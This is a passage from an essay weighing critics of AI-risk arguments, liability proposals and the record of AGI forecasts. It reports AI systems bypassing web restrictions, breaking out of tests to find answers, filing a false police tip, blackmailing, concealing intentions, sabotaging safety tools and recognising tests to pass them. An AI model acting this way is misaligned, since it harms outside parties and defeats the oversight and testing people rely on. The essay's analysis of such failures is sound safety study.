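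Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that one could say this about anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but no one takes the second idea seriously without some sign of a plot. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily companies would make them behave in a friendly way, but have insisted after each surprise that it fit their theory.

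The cookie comparison is not quite fair. The colleague has a human brain and grew up among people, and nobody spent months adjusting the connections in that brain to get cookies. S.K., a LessWrong commenter who answered the essay passage by passage, adds that no present model could take over or survive without people. A model with bad goals would gain nothing from trying, so we can infer little about its goals from the absence of plots.

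The theory is testable, however, because Yudkowsky and Soares already treat some observations as evidence for it. In an online appendix to their book, they list six, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. If blackmail supports the theory, then a lack of blackmail must count against the theory to some degree. Yudkowsky explained this rule in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

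Suppose a reader thinks the theory and its rival are equally likely. Under the theory, there is a 60 per cent chance that a new model will blackmail someone in a test, and under the rival, the chance is 30 per cent. If the model blackmails someone, the reader should raise the theory's probability from 50 to 67 per cent. If it doesn't, the reader should lower it to 36 per cent. The success of the advice training should therefore have made Yudkowsky a little less confident, just as the July test should have worried Goertzel.

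Barnett and colleagues see signs of human motives in the same six observations that Yudkowsky and Soares take as signs of alien ones, because flattery, blackmail and bigotry are human vices. The commenter S.K. is not reassured, since making AIs with such motives safe might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. S.K. also mentions behaviour that hardly any human would show, such as one ChatGPT version's fixation on spirals. Human-like motives would be only half a success for Goertzel, who needs AIs to inherit the better part of human nature.

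Barnett and colleagues also argue that training should shape an AI's motives more reliably than evolution shaped ours. Evolution could act on the brain only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They compare training to upbringing. Someone raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree. S.K. answers that societies have condemned sex outside marriage just as firmly, with much less success. The two examples are compatible, because an upbringing can determine what people believe without controlling what they do when tempted, and Mythos 5 showed much the same gap between belief and behavior.

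Goertzel's position is also hard to test. He cites good behavior by language models as evidence that intelligence and values go together, but he can explain bad behavior by saying that they are "fairly limited" systems trained for narrow rewards, without the structure for moral agency that he is trying to build into Hyperon. He may be right about Hyperon, but to make his claim testable he would have to say beforehand how he expects its behavior to change as it becomes more capable, and what result would change his mind.

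All of this evidence comes from models that people can switch off. None of them has had a real opportunity to take and keep control, so nobody has seen what a model would do with one. *Teaching Claude Why* shows decent behaviour carrying over from conversations to a fictional office, but that is a far smaller step than carrying over to a machine that could defy everyone. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved and that their methods may work less well on more capable models. A small fault in a model's values might hardly show while the model depends on human approval but matter enormously once it no longer does.

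## Will trouble show itself in time? Waiting, testing and liability

Most of the critics' practical advice assumes that faults in an AI's values will show while people can still correct them. Goertzel's plan to build early AGIs and study them depends on this, and so does Hanson's advice to spend little on controlling AI until there is something definite to control.

### The case for waiting

When AI Impacts interviewed Hanson in September 2019, he gave two reasons for waiting. People will know more about the problem later, and they will have more to spend on it because they can invest their money until then. At 5 per cent a year, a dollar grows to about $11.50 in 50 years but only to about $1.28 in five. The second reason is therefore strong for a distant problem and weak for a near one. At the time, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

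His interviewers suggested that researchers might start early to build up a field of AI safety. Hanson asked them to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He thought a field was worth building only shortly before anyone needed it. He also worried that if experts raised the alarm for years before the danger was acute, the public would have learned to ignore them by the time it was.

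Hanson thinks useful work on future problems usually starts from a concrete design. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) gives the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals sometimes seize control too, and Hanson thinks the usual safeguards against coups are mostly good enough. For machines that could hurt bystanders if they got out of control, such as cars and planes, he would rely on liability insurance.

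Hanson told AI Impacts that research on how people control their agents, such as employees, does not find clever agents harder to control. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that future AIs will be much more intelligent than any human organisation, so our success in managing organisations tells us very little about controlling AIs. The research Hanson cites is about people, and even the cleverest employee is not much cleverer than the manager.

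Hanson accepts that a local explosion would justify early work, because nobody could do much once it had begun. If one were equally likely in any year and the average wait were two centuries, the chance of one next year would be half a per cent, which he agrees is high enough to act on. He thinks such an explosion very unlikely, though, and is puzzled by experts who also reject the idea but still want to start work on AI risk now.

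Opponents of waiting could reply that, even without an intelligence explosion, waiting works only if the warning comes early enough for people to find a remedy and put it into use. If gradual progress gives three years' warning and the remedy takes eight years, somebody has to start work on it five years before the first warning.

Hanson's reasons for waiting have also weakened. In March 2023 he still thought it was far too early to learn much about controlling future AIs, but researchers now have plenty of concrete systems to study. If research on control becomes worthwhile once there are concrete designs, his argument supports a good deal of it today.

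### A price on near misses

Hanson also has a proposal for people who fear an explosion more than he does. In *Foom Liability* he looks for a policy that would bring large benefits if the risk is high and do little harm if it is low. He argues that for every scenario in which an AI explodes in power and kills everyone, there are probably many more in which it falls short of that. The AI might fail to hide its plans, fail to break free of its owners, or break free but be unable to do much. If owners had to pay heavily for these near misses, they would try to prevent them, and much of that effort would also help prevent the disaster.

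The law usually makes drivers pay for an accident only if they were careless. People who use dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, a rule that lawyers call strict liability. Hanson wants strict liability for AI because it is hard to judge how much care is enough, and he wants companies to carry insurance so that they can pay. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N.

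H is the harm to the victims. Policymakers choose M, which must be more than zero, and F, which must be more than one. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control of itself, stole from outsiders, or was negligently monitored by its owner.

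Suppose an AI does $10 million of harm, five of the conditions contribute, M is $1 million and F is 2. The owner owes $11 million × 2⁵, or $352 million. With none of the conditions, the bill would be $11 million, and with all eight it would be about $2.8 billion. M matters most when the harm is small. An AI that did $1,000 of damage under the same five conditions would still cost its owner about $32 million. Hanson later added that most of the money should go to a much wider group than the victims, presumably so that nobody has a reason to want to be harmed.

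Yudkowsky gave the idea qualified approval: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." Worldwide enforcement is a demanding condition, but without it a company could move to a country that lacks the rule.

The scheme, like the liability rules More favours, cannot work after everyone is dead. Hanson answers that near misses will come first and will be much more common. They have to be very common if fines are to reflect the full danger. The host of AXRP notes in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that US regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that price, the death of 8.2 billion people would cost $82 quadrillion. With a thousand near misses for every disaster, the average fine would have to be $82 trillion. Weil says in the same episode that insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. If no fine could exceed that,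 there would have to be about eight million near misses for each disaster.

So liability cannot make a company bear the whole expected cost of extinction. It could still help, because a company facing a $352 million bill has a strong reason to watch its AI more closely.

### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts from the same idea but sets the fine differently. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that using this AI carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe too large to insure, with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion,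 which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

Hanson's formula gives a much smaller figure. If three of his conditions contributed (the AI acted as an agent, it deceived people, and its owner monitored it negligently), the damages would be $88 million with the earlier values of M and F. Raising F to 5.7 would bring them to about $2 billion, but the same harm under all eight conditions would then cost about $12 trillion.

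Weil told AXRP that Hanson's formula seemed fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight and treats each as either present or absent, although an AI might be "sorta kinda self-improving". According to Weil, Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil would rather have them estimate the danger itself.

However, the fine then depends on the chance of catastrophe, which is what people disagree about. A jury that put that chance in the clinical trial at one in a million would add $1 million, and one that put it at 5 per cent would add $50 billion. Hanson designed his policy not to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. Weil answers that every safety policy rests on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can make a better one than a regulator because it has seen how the AI failed. I think that is right about a particular machine, but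 seeing how an AI deceived some patients would not help a jury much in judging whether it could have caused a trillion dollars of damage.

Weil prefers liability to detailed safety rules because nobody yet knows which rules would make a very capable AI safe. Liability leaves that problem to companies, which know more than the government does. It also gives them a reason to delay a release if better safety tools are six months away. Compulsory insurance would help with companies that do not believe in the danger, because they would have to convince an insurer that the risk is low.

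American courts are unlikely to adopt the scheme on their own. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the harm. Weil therefore looks to legislatures, which could also make the rules clear before the first case reached court.

### Failures that surfaced late

Hanson expects companies to find problems with their AIs. In his Quillette essay, he writes that an AI's values are "constantly revealed in typical AI behaviors", and that its makers and customers will monitor it frequently because they bear most of the losses from its mistakes.

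Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

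Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in more detail. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

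Hanson could fairly say that things went as he expected. The failures did little harm, and the company found them and responded. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that detects attempts to break out of a test, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. The company's researchers also agree with Hanson about the value of concrete cases. Anthropic writes that once developers can point to an agent that altered records or hid a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

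But an owner could miss these failures more easily than the taxi firm's. A scheduler that strands passengers is failing at its job, so its owner soon hears about it. Haiku 4.5, however, filled in the form it had set out to fill in. Anthropic's report calls most of the behaviour it describes "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot otherwise finish a task. An owner who checks only whether the task was finished will see a success. The false tip was also a problem for the police, who were neither the model's maker nor its customer.

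More serious failures took longer to find. Willison's *30th July 2026* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. This prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude had got into real outside systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search missed. Staff found the missing records in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

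The January incident thus stayed hidden for about seven months and came to light only after a rival's accident and preparations for an outside review. Such a delay would be dangerous in the fast-growing economy that Hanson himself forecasts. If output doubled every three months, the economy would grow about fivefold in seven months.

The false tip also exposes a weakness in his formula. If a court counted the harm as close to zero but found that the model had acted as an agent and deceived people, then with M at $1 million and F at 2, Anthropic would owe $4 million, or $8 million if it had also monitored the model negligently. A company that searches its records and reports what it finds is certain to pay the $4 million, while one that never looks pays $8 million only if somebody else finds out. Not looking is therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one half,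 and in Philadelphia it was probably very low. Policymakers could correct this by giving a large discount to companies that report their own failures, or by making negligent monitoring count for much more than the other conditions.

### An AI that hides its aims

All of these failures left records that people could read. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done in the four security incidents. These cases therefore show that a company will eventually find failures that nobody is hiding. Hanson needs more than that, because in the scenario behind *Foom Liability*, the owners see nothing alarming until the AI can either hide its plans well or resist the owners.

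An AI that waited for such a moment would produce few near misses, so its owner would have little reason to fear a fine. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely. He also warns that companies may remove the causes of small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. Similarly, training a model on one kind of dilemma improved its results on that test but not on broader audits.

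Weil has reasons to expect warnings. An AI might care only about finishing its clinical trial and not mind if people discover the fraud afterwards. Even an AI with larger ambitions might act too early and fail, because if it waits, its developers may retrain it and change its goals. This is a good argument for expecting some near misses, but it is weaker for an AI that can judge its chances accurately.

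IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which an experimental Anthropic model began to conceal its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. Hanson can count this as an early warning, since the researchers caught it. But researchers cannot count the models that conceal their intentions successfully.

Tests are the usual way to look for hidden aims, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a test of its ability to find obscure facts online and then decrypted the answers. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

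A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In the four security incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and a model that believes this may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone. To check whether this belief explained the attacks, Anthropic's researchers altered one record to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Its conduct in the UK institute's July test, which Anthropic reviewed separately, raised the same question.

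A test can be much weaker if models recognise it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and that a test would expose 90 per cent of such models if they did not recognise it. A model without such aims always passes. A pass then lowers the chance of hidden aims from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If dangerous models recognise the test 95 per cent of the time and behave well whenever they do, a pass lowers it only to 9.6 per cent. A failure would be just as alarming as before, because only models with hidden aims can fail.

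Tests can miss rare faults even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. A thousand test runs without misbehaviour are good evidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar tasks, but that could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

Random checks on ordinary work avoid part of the problem, because a model that cannot tell which jobs people will inspect has to behave well in all of them or risk being caught. This is the best version of Hanson's case, since companies can run such checks constantly and at modest cost. The checks work as long as the model expects that people could punish or retrain it if they caught it. If it could prevent them from doing so, the checks would give it no reason to behave well.

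## How the critics' forecasts fared

Hanson's advice to wait made most sense if human-level AI was very far off, and he had a method for estimating how far. Goertzel and Kurzweil have given much earlier dates, as Yudkowsky did in his youth. Some of those dates have passed, and others are now close enough to judge.

### A survey that pointed to the year 2392

In the summer of 2012 Hanson presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI, nearly two decades after leaving AI research. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that watched short videos and described each one in a sentence. Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* reports that human judges accepted 26.7 per cent of the sentences as true and thought 7.9 per cent described an important event. He considered this a good result for such a hard problem.

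He then guessed that researchers had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in the past twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked senior researchers he met elsewhere for their estimates. The table combines his notes with the list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

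| Year | Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | Steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | |
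| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slowing |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Speeding up |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Speeding up |
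| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | |

From the first few answers, Hanson concluded that if the pace did not change, human-level AI was probably at least a century away and might take many centuries. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Asya Bergal converted each answer into a date. If someone said in 2012 that the previous 20 years had brought 5 per cent of the progress needed for human-level AI, all of it would take 400 years. Subtracting those 20 years, and the 8 between 2012 and 2020, leaves 372. The median for the whole survey was also 372 years, which put human-level AI in 2392.

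### Why the survey misled

The calculation assumes that progress continues at its average past rate. But if a program's ability doubles every three years, and human level is 1,000 times its starting point, the program will have covered about 10 per cent of the distance after 20 years. The rest would take another 180 years at the average rate so far, but only about ten if the doubling continues.

Some of Hanson's experts were noticing a change like this. Of the nine who commented on the pace of progress, four said it was speeding up, but none did so before Dollar in May 2014. Kelley had seen acceleration only in the previous two or three years, and Kautz and Legault in the previous five, when deep learning was spreading through the field. When AI Impacts first wrote up the survey in December 2014, only Dollar had reported acceleration. The opening of its page still gives the count as one,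 although the table below it lists four.

Even "steady" progress had depended on rapidly improving computers. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. Another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶, far exceeding the usual estimates of the computation it took for evolution to produce a human brain. So either the experts' percentages did not measure what Hanson's forecast required, or human-level AI needs an implausibly large amount of computing.

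The survey also treated AI as a set of separate fields, with human-level AI arriving when the median field reached human level. Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because people can always redefine a field in hindsight to fit its successes. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not allow for a method that would advance many of the fields together, as language models did. Cardie's figure of 20 per cent implied 80 more years for language, and Kautz's implied 180. Within about a decade, programs were translating, summarising and answering questions well enough for more than a billion people to use them.

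In 2016 AI Impacts put the same kind of question to a larger group of machine-learning researchers and got a very different answer. Sixty-seven per cent said that progress in their field was accelerating, and by Bergal's method the median answer implied human-level AI in 2056. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When Bergal kept only such people, the median moved to 2162, but there were just eight of them. The median for those with less than ten years' experience was 2044.

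Hanson trusted veteran researchers because they know how many problems remain unsolved. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that people who think about AI in the abstract overlook messy details, much as someone may feel sure of a happy marriage but less sure about next week. He also noticed that researchers gave much later dates, by roughly a factor of two, when asked when most people would lose their jobs than when asked when machines could do nearly everything. He was right that their answers were inconsistent. But the veterans were counting obstacles to the old methods, and newcomers may have had a better sense of what the new methods could do.

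Hanson also said in 2019 that past experience is a good guide only while the problems, tools and incentives stay much the same. That condition protects his forecast from strict refutation, but he saw no sign that it had failed. To him the boom looked like those of the 1960s and the 1990s, when people had also pointed to astonishing demonstrations. He thought AlphaGo was no more unusual than earlier successes.

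His confidence was a more serious mistake than his central estimate. He reasoned that if progress comes in many small steps, its pace is predictable, so "it'll take 10% less or 10% more". With a wait of two centuries, that margin rules out an arrival before about 2199.

### A boom that has not bust

In December 2016 Hanson made a separate forecast about deep learning. *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* compares deep learning to an invention that improves only the largest pipes. Those pipes make vivid demonstrations, but most of the value is in small ones. Similarly, he thought, most firms that wanted advanced machine learning really needed cleaner data and linear regression, a simple statistical method. He concluded that deep learning could not "remake the world economy in two decades", and that to the extent the boom depended on such hopes, it "must soon bust".

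Hanson had said that a true revolution would produce huge new revenue streams across a very wide range of uses. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue reached $10 billion in June 2025, up from $5.5 billion the year before. It has kept growing quickly since, and this looks a good deal more like a revolution than he expected.

The pipe comparison failed because it assumed that every firm would train a system on its own data. A small firm has too little data for that, but a laboratory can train one system on the enormous problem of predicting the next piece of text, then rent it to millions of people for small jobs such as correcting a letter or tidying a spreadsheet.

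Hanson may still be right about the economy. His two-decade forecast runs until 2036, and AI has put nowhere near half of all workers out of work. His test for a break with the past was demanding, since machines would have to displace drivers and ten other occupations of that size in the same period.

### Ems first

Hanson thought ordinary AI could be centuries away at today's pace, but that thinking machines would probably arrive sooner, as ems. He measured the remaining work on ordinary AI in doublings of the world economy. At one doubling every 15 years, three centuries contain 20 doublings. If ems arrived halfway through and made the economy double every month, the last ten doublings would take ten months. On this view, ordinary AI could arrive soon after the first ems.

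Making an em requires a detailed scan of a whole brain, a good model of how each kind of brain cell behaves, and a computer large enough to run the emulation. Nobody has yet made a working em of a person. Language models needed none of this, because people had already written down much of what they know.

When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, Hanson still guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. He gave emulation only a slight edge, so the forecast would count little against him if it proved wrong. Emulation now looks much less likely to come first, since language models have advanced a long way in a few years and emulating a human brain still requires several things nobody can do.

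### Goertzel's ten years

Goertzel erred in the opposite direction. The New Atlantis (2009) reports that he told that year's Singularity Summit about his 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and said he now had seven years left, which still meant 2016. He added that it would take ten years only if people really tried. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* (2007) mentions his similar claim that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could produce a viable general AI in less than a decade, and notes that the head of an AI company probably had an interest in saying so.

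By 2016 nobody had built an AGI, with OpenCog or anything else. Goertzel can answer that he lacked the resources of a Manhattan Project. He ended his 2009 talk by saying that the work needed money and C++ programmers, and he never got nearly enough of either. Companies have since spent far more than the Manhattan Project cost, but on neural networks. His forecast is therefore hard to refute, and for the same reason he gets no credit for it. Other people reached many of OpenCog's early goals first, by a different method.

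*Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) discusses a more recent prediction by Goertzel, who now expects AGI around 2029. He still doubts that bigger language models will achieve it by themselves. In 2009 he described a system that would combine several kinds of memory, such as those for facts, events and skills, in a single store of knowledge, and he called the benefit "cognitive synergy".

It is still unsettled whether his doubt about language models is right, but the evidence increasingly counts against it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), a professional forecaster describes a related doubt. A year earlier, he had thought language models were poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he changed his mind when they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

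The leading systems combine a language model with search tools, stored notes and proof checkers. If such a system became an AGI, Goertzel could credit the combination and say that the model alone would have failed, while the laboratories could credit their language models. To make his claim testable, he would need to specify in advance how much had to be added to a language model for the result to count in his favour.

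### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil has predicted human-level machines by 2029 since 1999, when most specialists found the date wildly optimistic. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book says that by 2029 a machine will be able to pass the Turing test, in which a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a stronger version, in which an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Chatbots already fool many people in short conversations, so the first claim may come true well before the second.

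Kurzweil reached his dates mainly by extrapolating the price of computing. He expected a thousand dollars to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s, and he combined such figures with a guess at how much computing it would take to transform society. This method was cruder than counting unsolved problems, but it worked better because deep learning turned computing power into ability with much less hand-written software than the experts who counted problems expected. Those experts would have called Kurzweil's method naive because it ignores the difficulty of writing the software.

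Not all of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are reliable. In 2010 he rated his past predictions 86 per cent accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower. His prediction that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines depends on advances in brain implants, which cheap computing cannot provide.

### Yudkowsky's dates

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were at least as bold as those of his critics. In September 1999 he told the Extropians list that AI researchers would take until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". He wanted to finish by 2005.

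Six weeks later Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, set out the timetable he hoped for. On 8 January 2008 his institute would run its AI on the world's spare computers. The AI would begin to rewrite itself at 9 a.m. and take over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement at 10 a.m. By 11 a.m. its microscopic machines would be copying themselves throughout the atmosphere. The singularity would arrive at 2 p.m., without fuss or mess and too quickly for anyone to panic.

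This was a wish, as was the 2010 target in his plan for the institute. But by January 2001 Yudkowsky was also making a forecast. A list member remarked that his date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that the member could rely on it. He had changed the date mainly because he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, because brain cells fire only about 200 times a second and he thought the brain wasted most of its parallel power making up for this slowness.

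His forecasts for nanotechnology were more precise. *The Plan to Singularity* uses "CRNS time", for "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning the date a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nothing else transformed the world first. He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 per cent chance between 2007 and 2015, with even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. Nobody has yet built the self-copying machines he had in mind, so even his 95 per cent range was too early.

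Ben Garfinkel collected several of these forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, and says he picked bad ones. He thinks they show Yudkowsky's habit of making dramatic, overconfident predictions, and notes that Yudkowsky's present near-certainty of doom resembles his old view of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was only about 20 at the time and has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. He had also called his date of 2008 or 2010 a guess that depended on funding. Garfinkel replies that Yudkowsky has written at length about his early mistakes, but mostly about his failure to see the danger of AI rather than his failures as a forecaster.

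Yudkowsky has since avoided naming years because he thinks doing so tends to harm one's thinking. That may be wise, but it also makes his forecasts very hard to prove wrong.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

People who expected AI to be useful only for narrow tasks until late in the century were wrong. The leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 alone, it proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and produced the two proofs that VP ≠ VNP.

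AI has also become good at forecasting. De Neufville reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

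The models have not yet met the stricter standard of human-level ability in every area. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes both the year's breakthroughs and AI's continuing difficulty running a business in its main evidence.

The heads of the laboratories expect to close the gap soon. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports an earlier date from Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, though for a less demanding kind of AGI.

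Company leaders have money to raise, but their recent record is good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the past 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive in two to nine years. But a test over 18 months of rapid progress favors whoever predicted the fastest progress, and progress could slow.

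### Timing, method and power

Nobody can make a final judgment of the forecasts' timing until AGI arrives, so the table shows how far off each would be if it arrived in 2030 or in 2060. Yudkowsky and Goertzel were predicting a singularity, while the others were predicting human-level AI, so the forecasts are not all for the same event.

| Forecast | Date | Error if AGI arrives in 2030 | Error if AGI arrives in 2060 |
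|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | About 2008 | 22 years too early | 52 years too early |
| Goertzel, 2006 and 2009 | 2016 | 14 years too early | 44 years too early |
| Yudkowsky, 1999, without his own project | 2020 | 10 years too early | 40 years too early |
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | 2029 | 1 year too early | 31 years too early |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2016 | 2056 | 26 years too late | 4 years too early |
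| Hanson, 2012 | 2112 or later | At least 82 years too late | At least 52 years too late |

If the laboratory heads are roughly right about timing, Kurzweil's forecast was the most accurate and Hanson's was by far the least. Even the optimists whose dates have already passed would be much closer than Hanson. A long delay would change the order, but even a delay until 2060 would only make Hanson's forecast as accurate as Yudkowsky's earliest one.

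Everyone was partly wrong about how AI would be built. Kurzweil saw how much cheap computing would matter. Hanson also argued in 2008 that hardware and accumulated knowledge drive progress. Garfinkel thinks recent AI fits that side of the debate better, but he adds that Hanson was not picturing deep learning either. Hanson's ems have not arrived, and the many separate modules he expected AI to need turned out to be unnecessary. Goertzel's design has not produced the systems people use.

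In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of brilliant original programming, and was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". The second approach is a fair rough description of how engineers make today's models, and he has since had some credit for expecting a simple recipe. He also thought in 2000 that the work would probably take a whole industry. By January 2001 he believed he could do it himself, and in 2008 he still pictured a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement". His 2000 view of the scale was closer to the truth, since the leading projects now fill enormous data centres.

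Hanson's forecast of the distribution of power has fared best, since several companies remain close together and none has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Goertzel hoped for a network that millions of people would own and govern, but a few rich companies control the strongest models. Kurzweil expected people to share in the new intelligence by connecting their brains to it, but so far they use it through monthly subscriptions.

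### When a wrong date matters

A wrong forecast of when AI will arrive does not refute the forecaster's arguments about its risks. Yudkowsky's argument about goals does not depend on whether superhuman AI arrives in 2008 or 2048, and Hanson's reasons for thinking that discoveries spread would be just as good if human-level AI were five years away. Wrong dates do weaken the case for taking a forecaster's word. Garfinkel makes this point about Yudkowsky: people should read his arguments but not adopt his confidence. The same advice applies to Hanson's estimate that the chance of a local explosion is below 1 per cent.

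Some advice does depend on the forecast date. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that someone should always be asking whether it was time to work on AI risk, and that "a dozen could be fine". He could justify perhaps a hundred researchers if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory. That was reasonable if there was a century or more to go. But following his advice would have left about a dozen specialists when chatbots arrived three years later, and training more takes years. Even someone who was 90 per cent sure of Hanson's date in 2019 should have wanted more researchers, because a 10 per cent chance of needing them within a decade or two was worth preparing for.

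Yudkowsky's early advice depended just as heavily on a predicted date, because he was racing to build a seed AI before nanotechnology arrived. The nanotechnology did not arrive, so there was no need to hurry. His mistaken date was more dangerous than Hanson's because it gave him a reason to rush a machine that, by his own later account, would have killed everyone if it had worked.

The case for halting AI today also depends partly on timing. A halt now might prevent a disaster if superhuman AI is three years away. If it is 40 years away, a halt would mostly hold back useful and fairly safe systems, and people would have to keep it in force for decades before it did any good. Supporters can correctly answer that nobody will know which situation they are in until very late, and the record of these forecasts is strong evidence for that.

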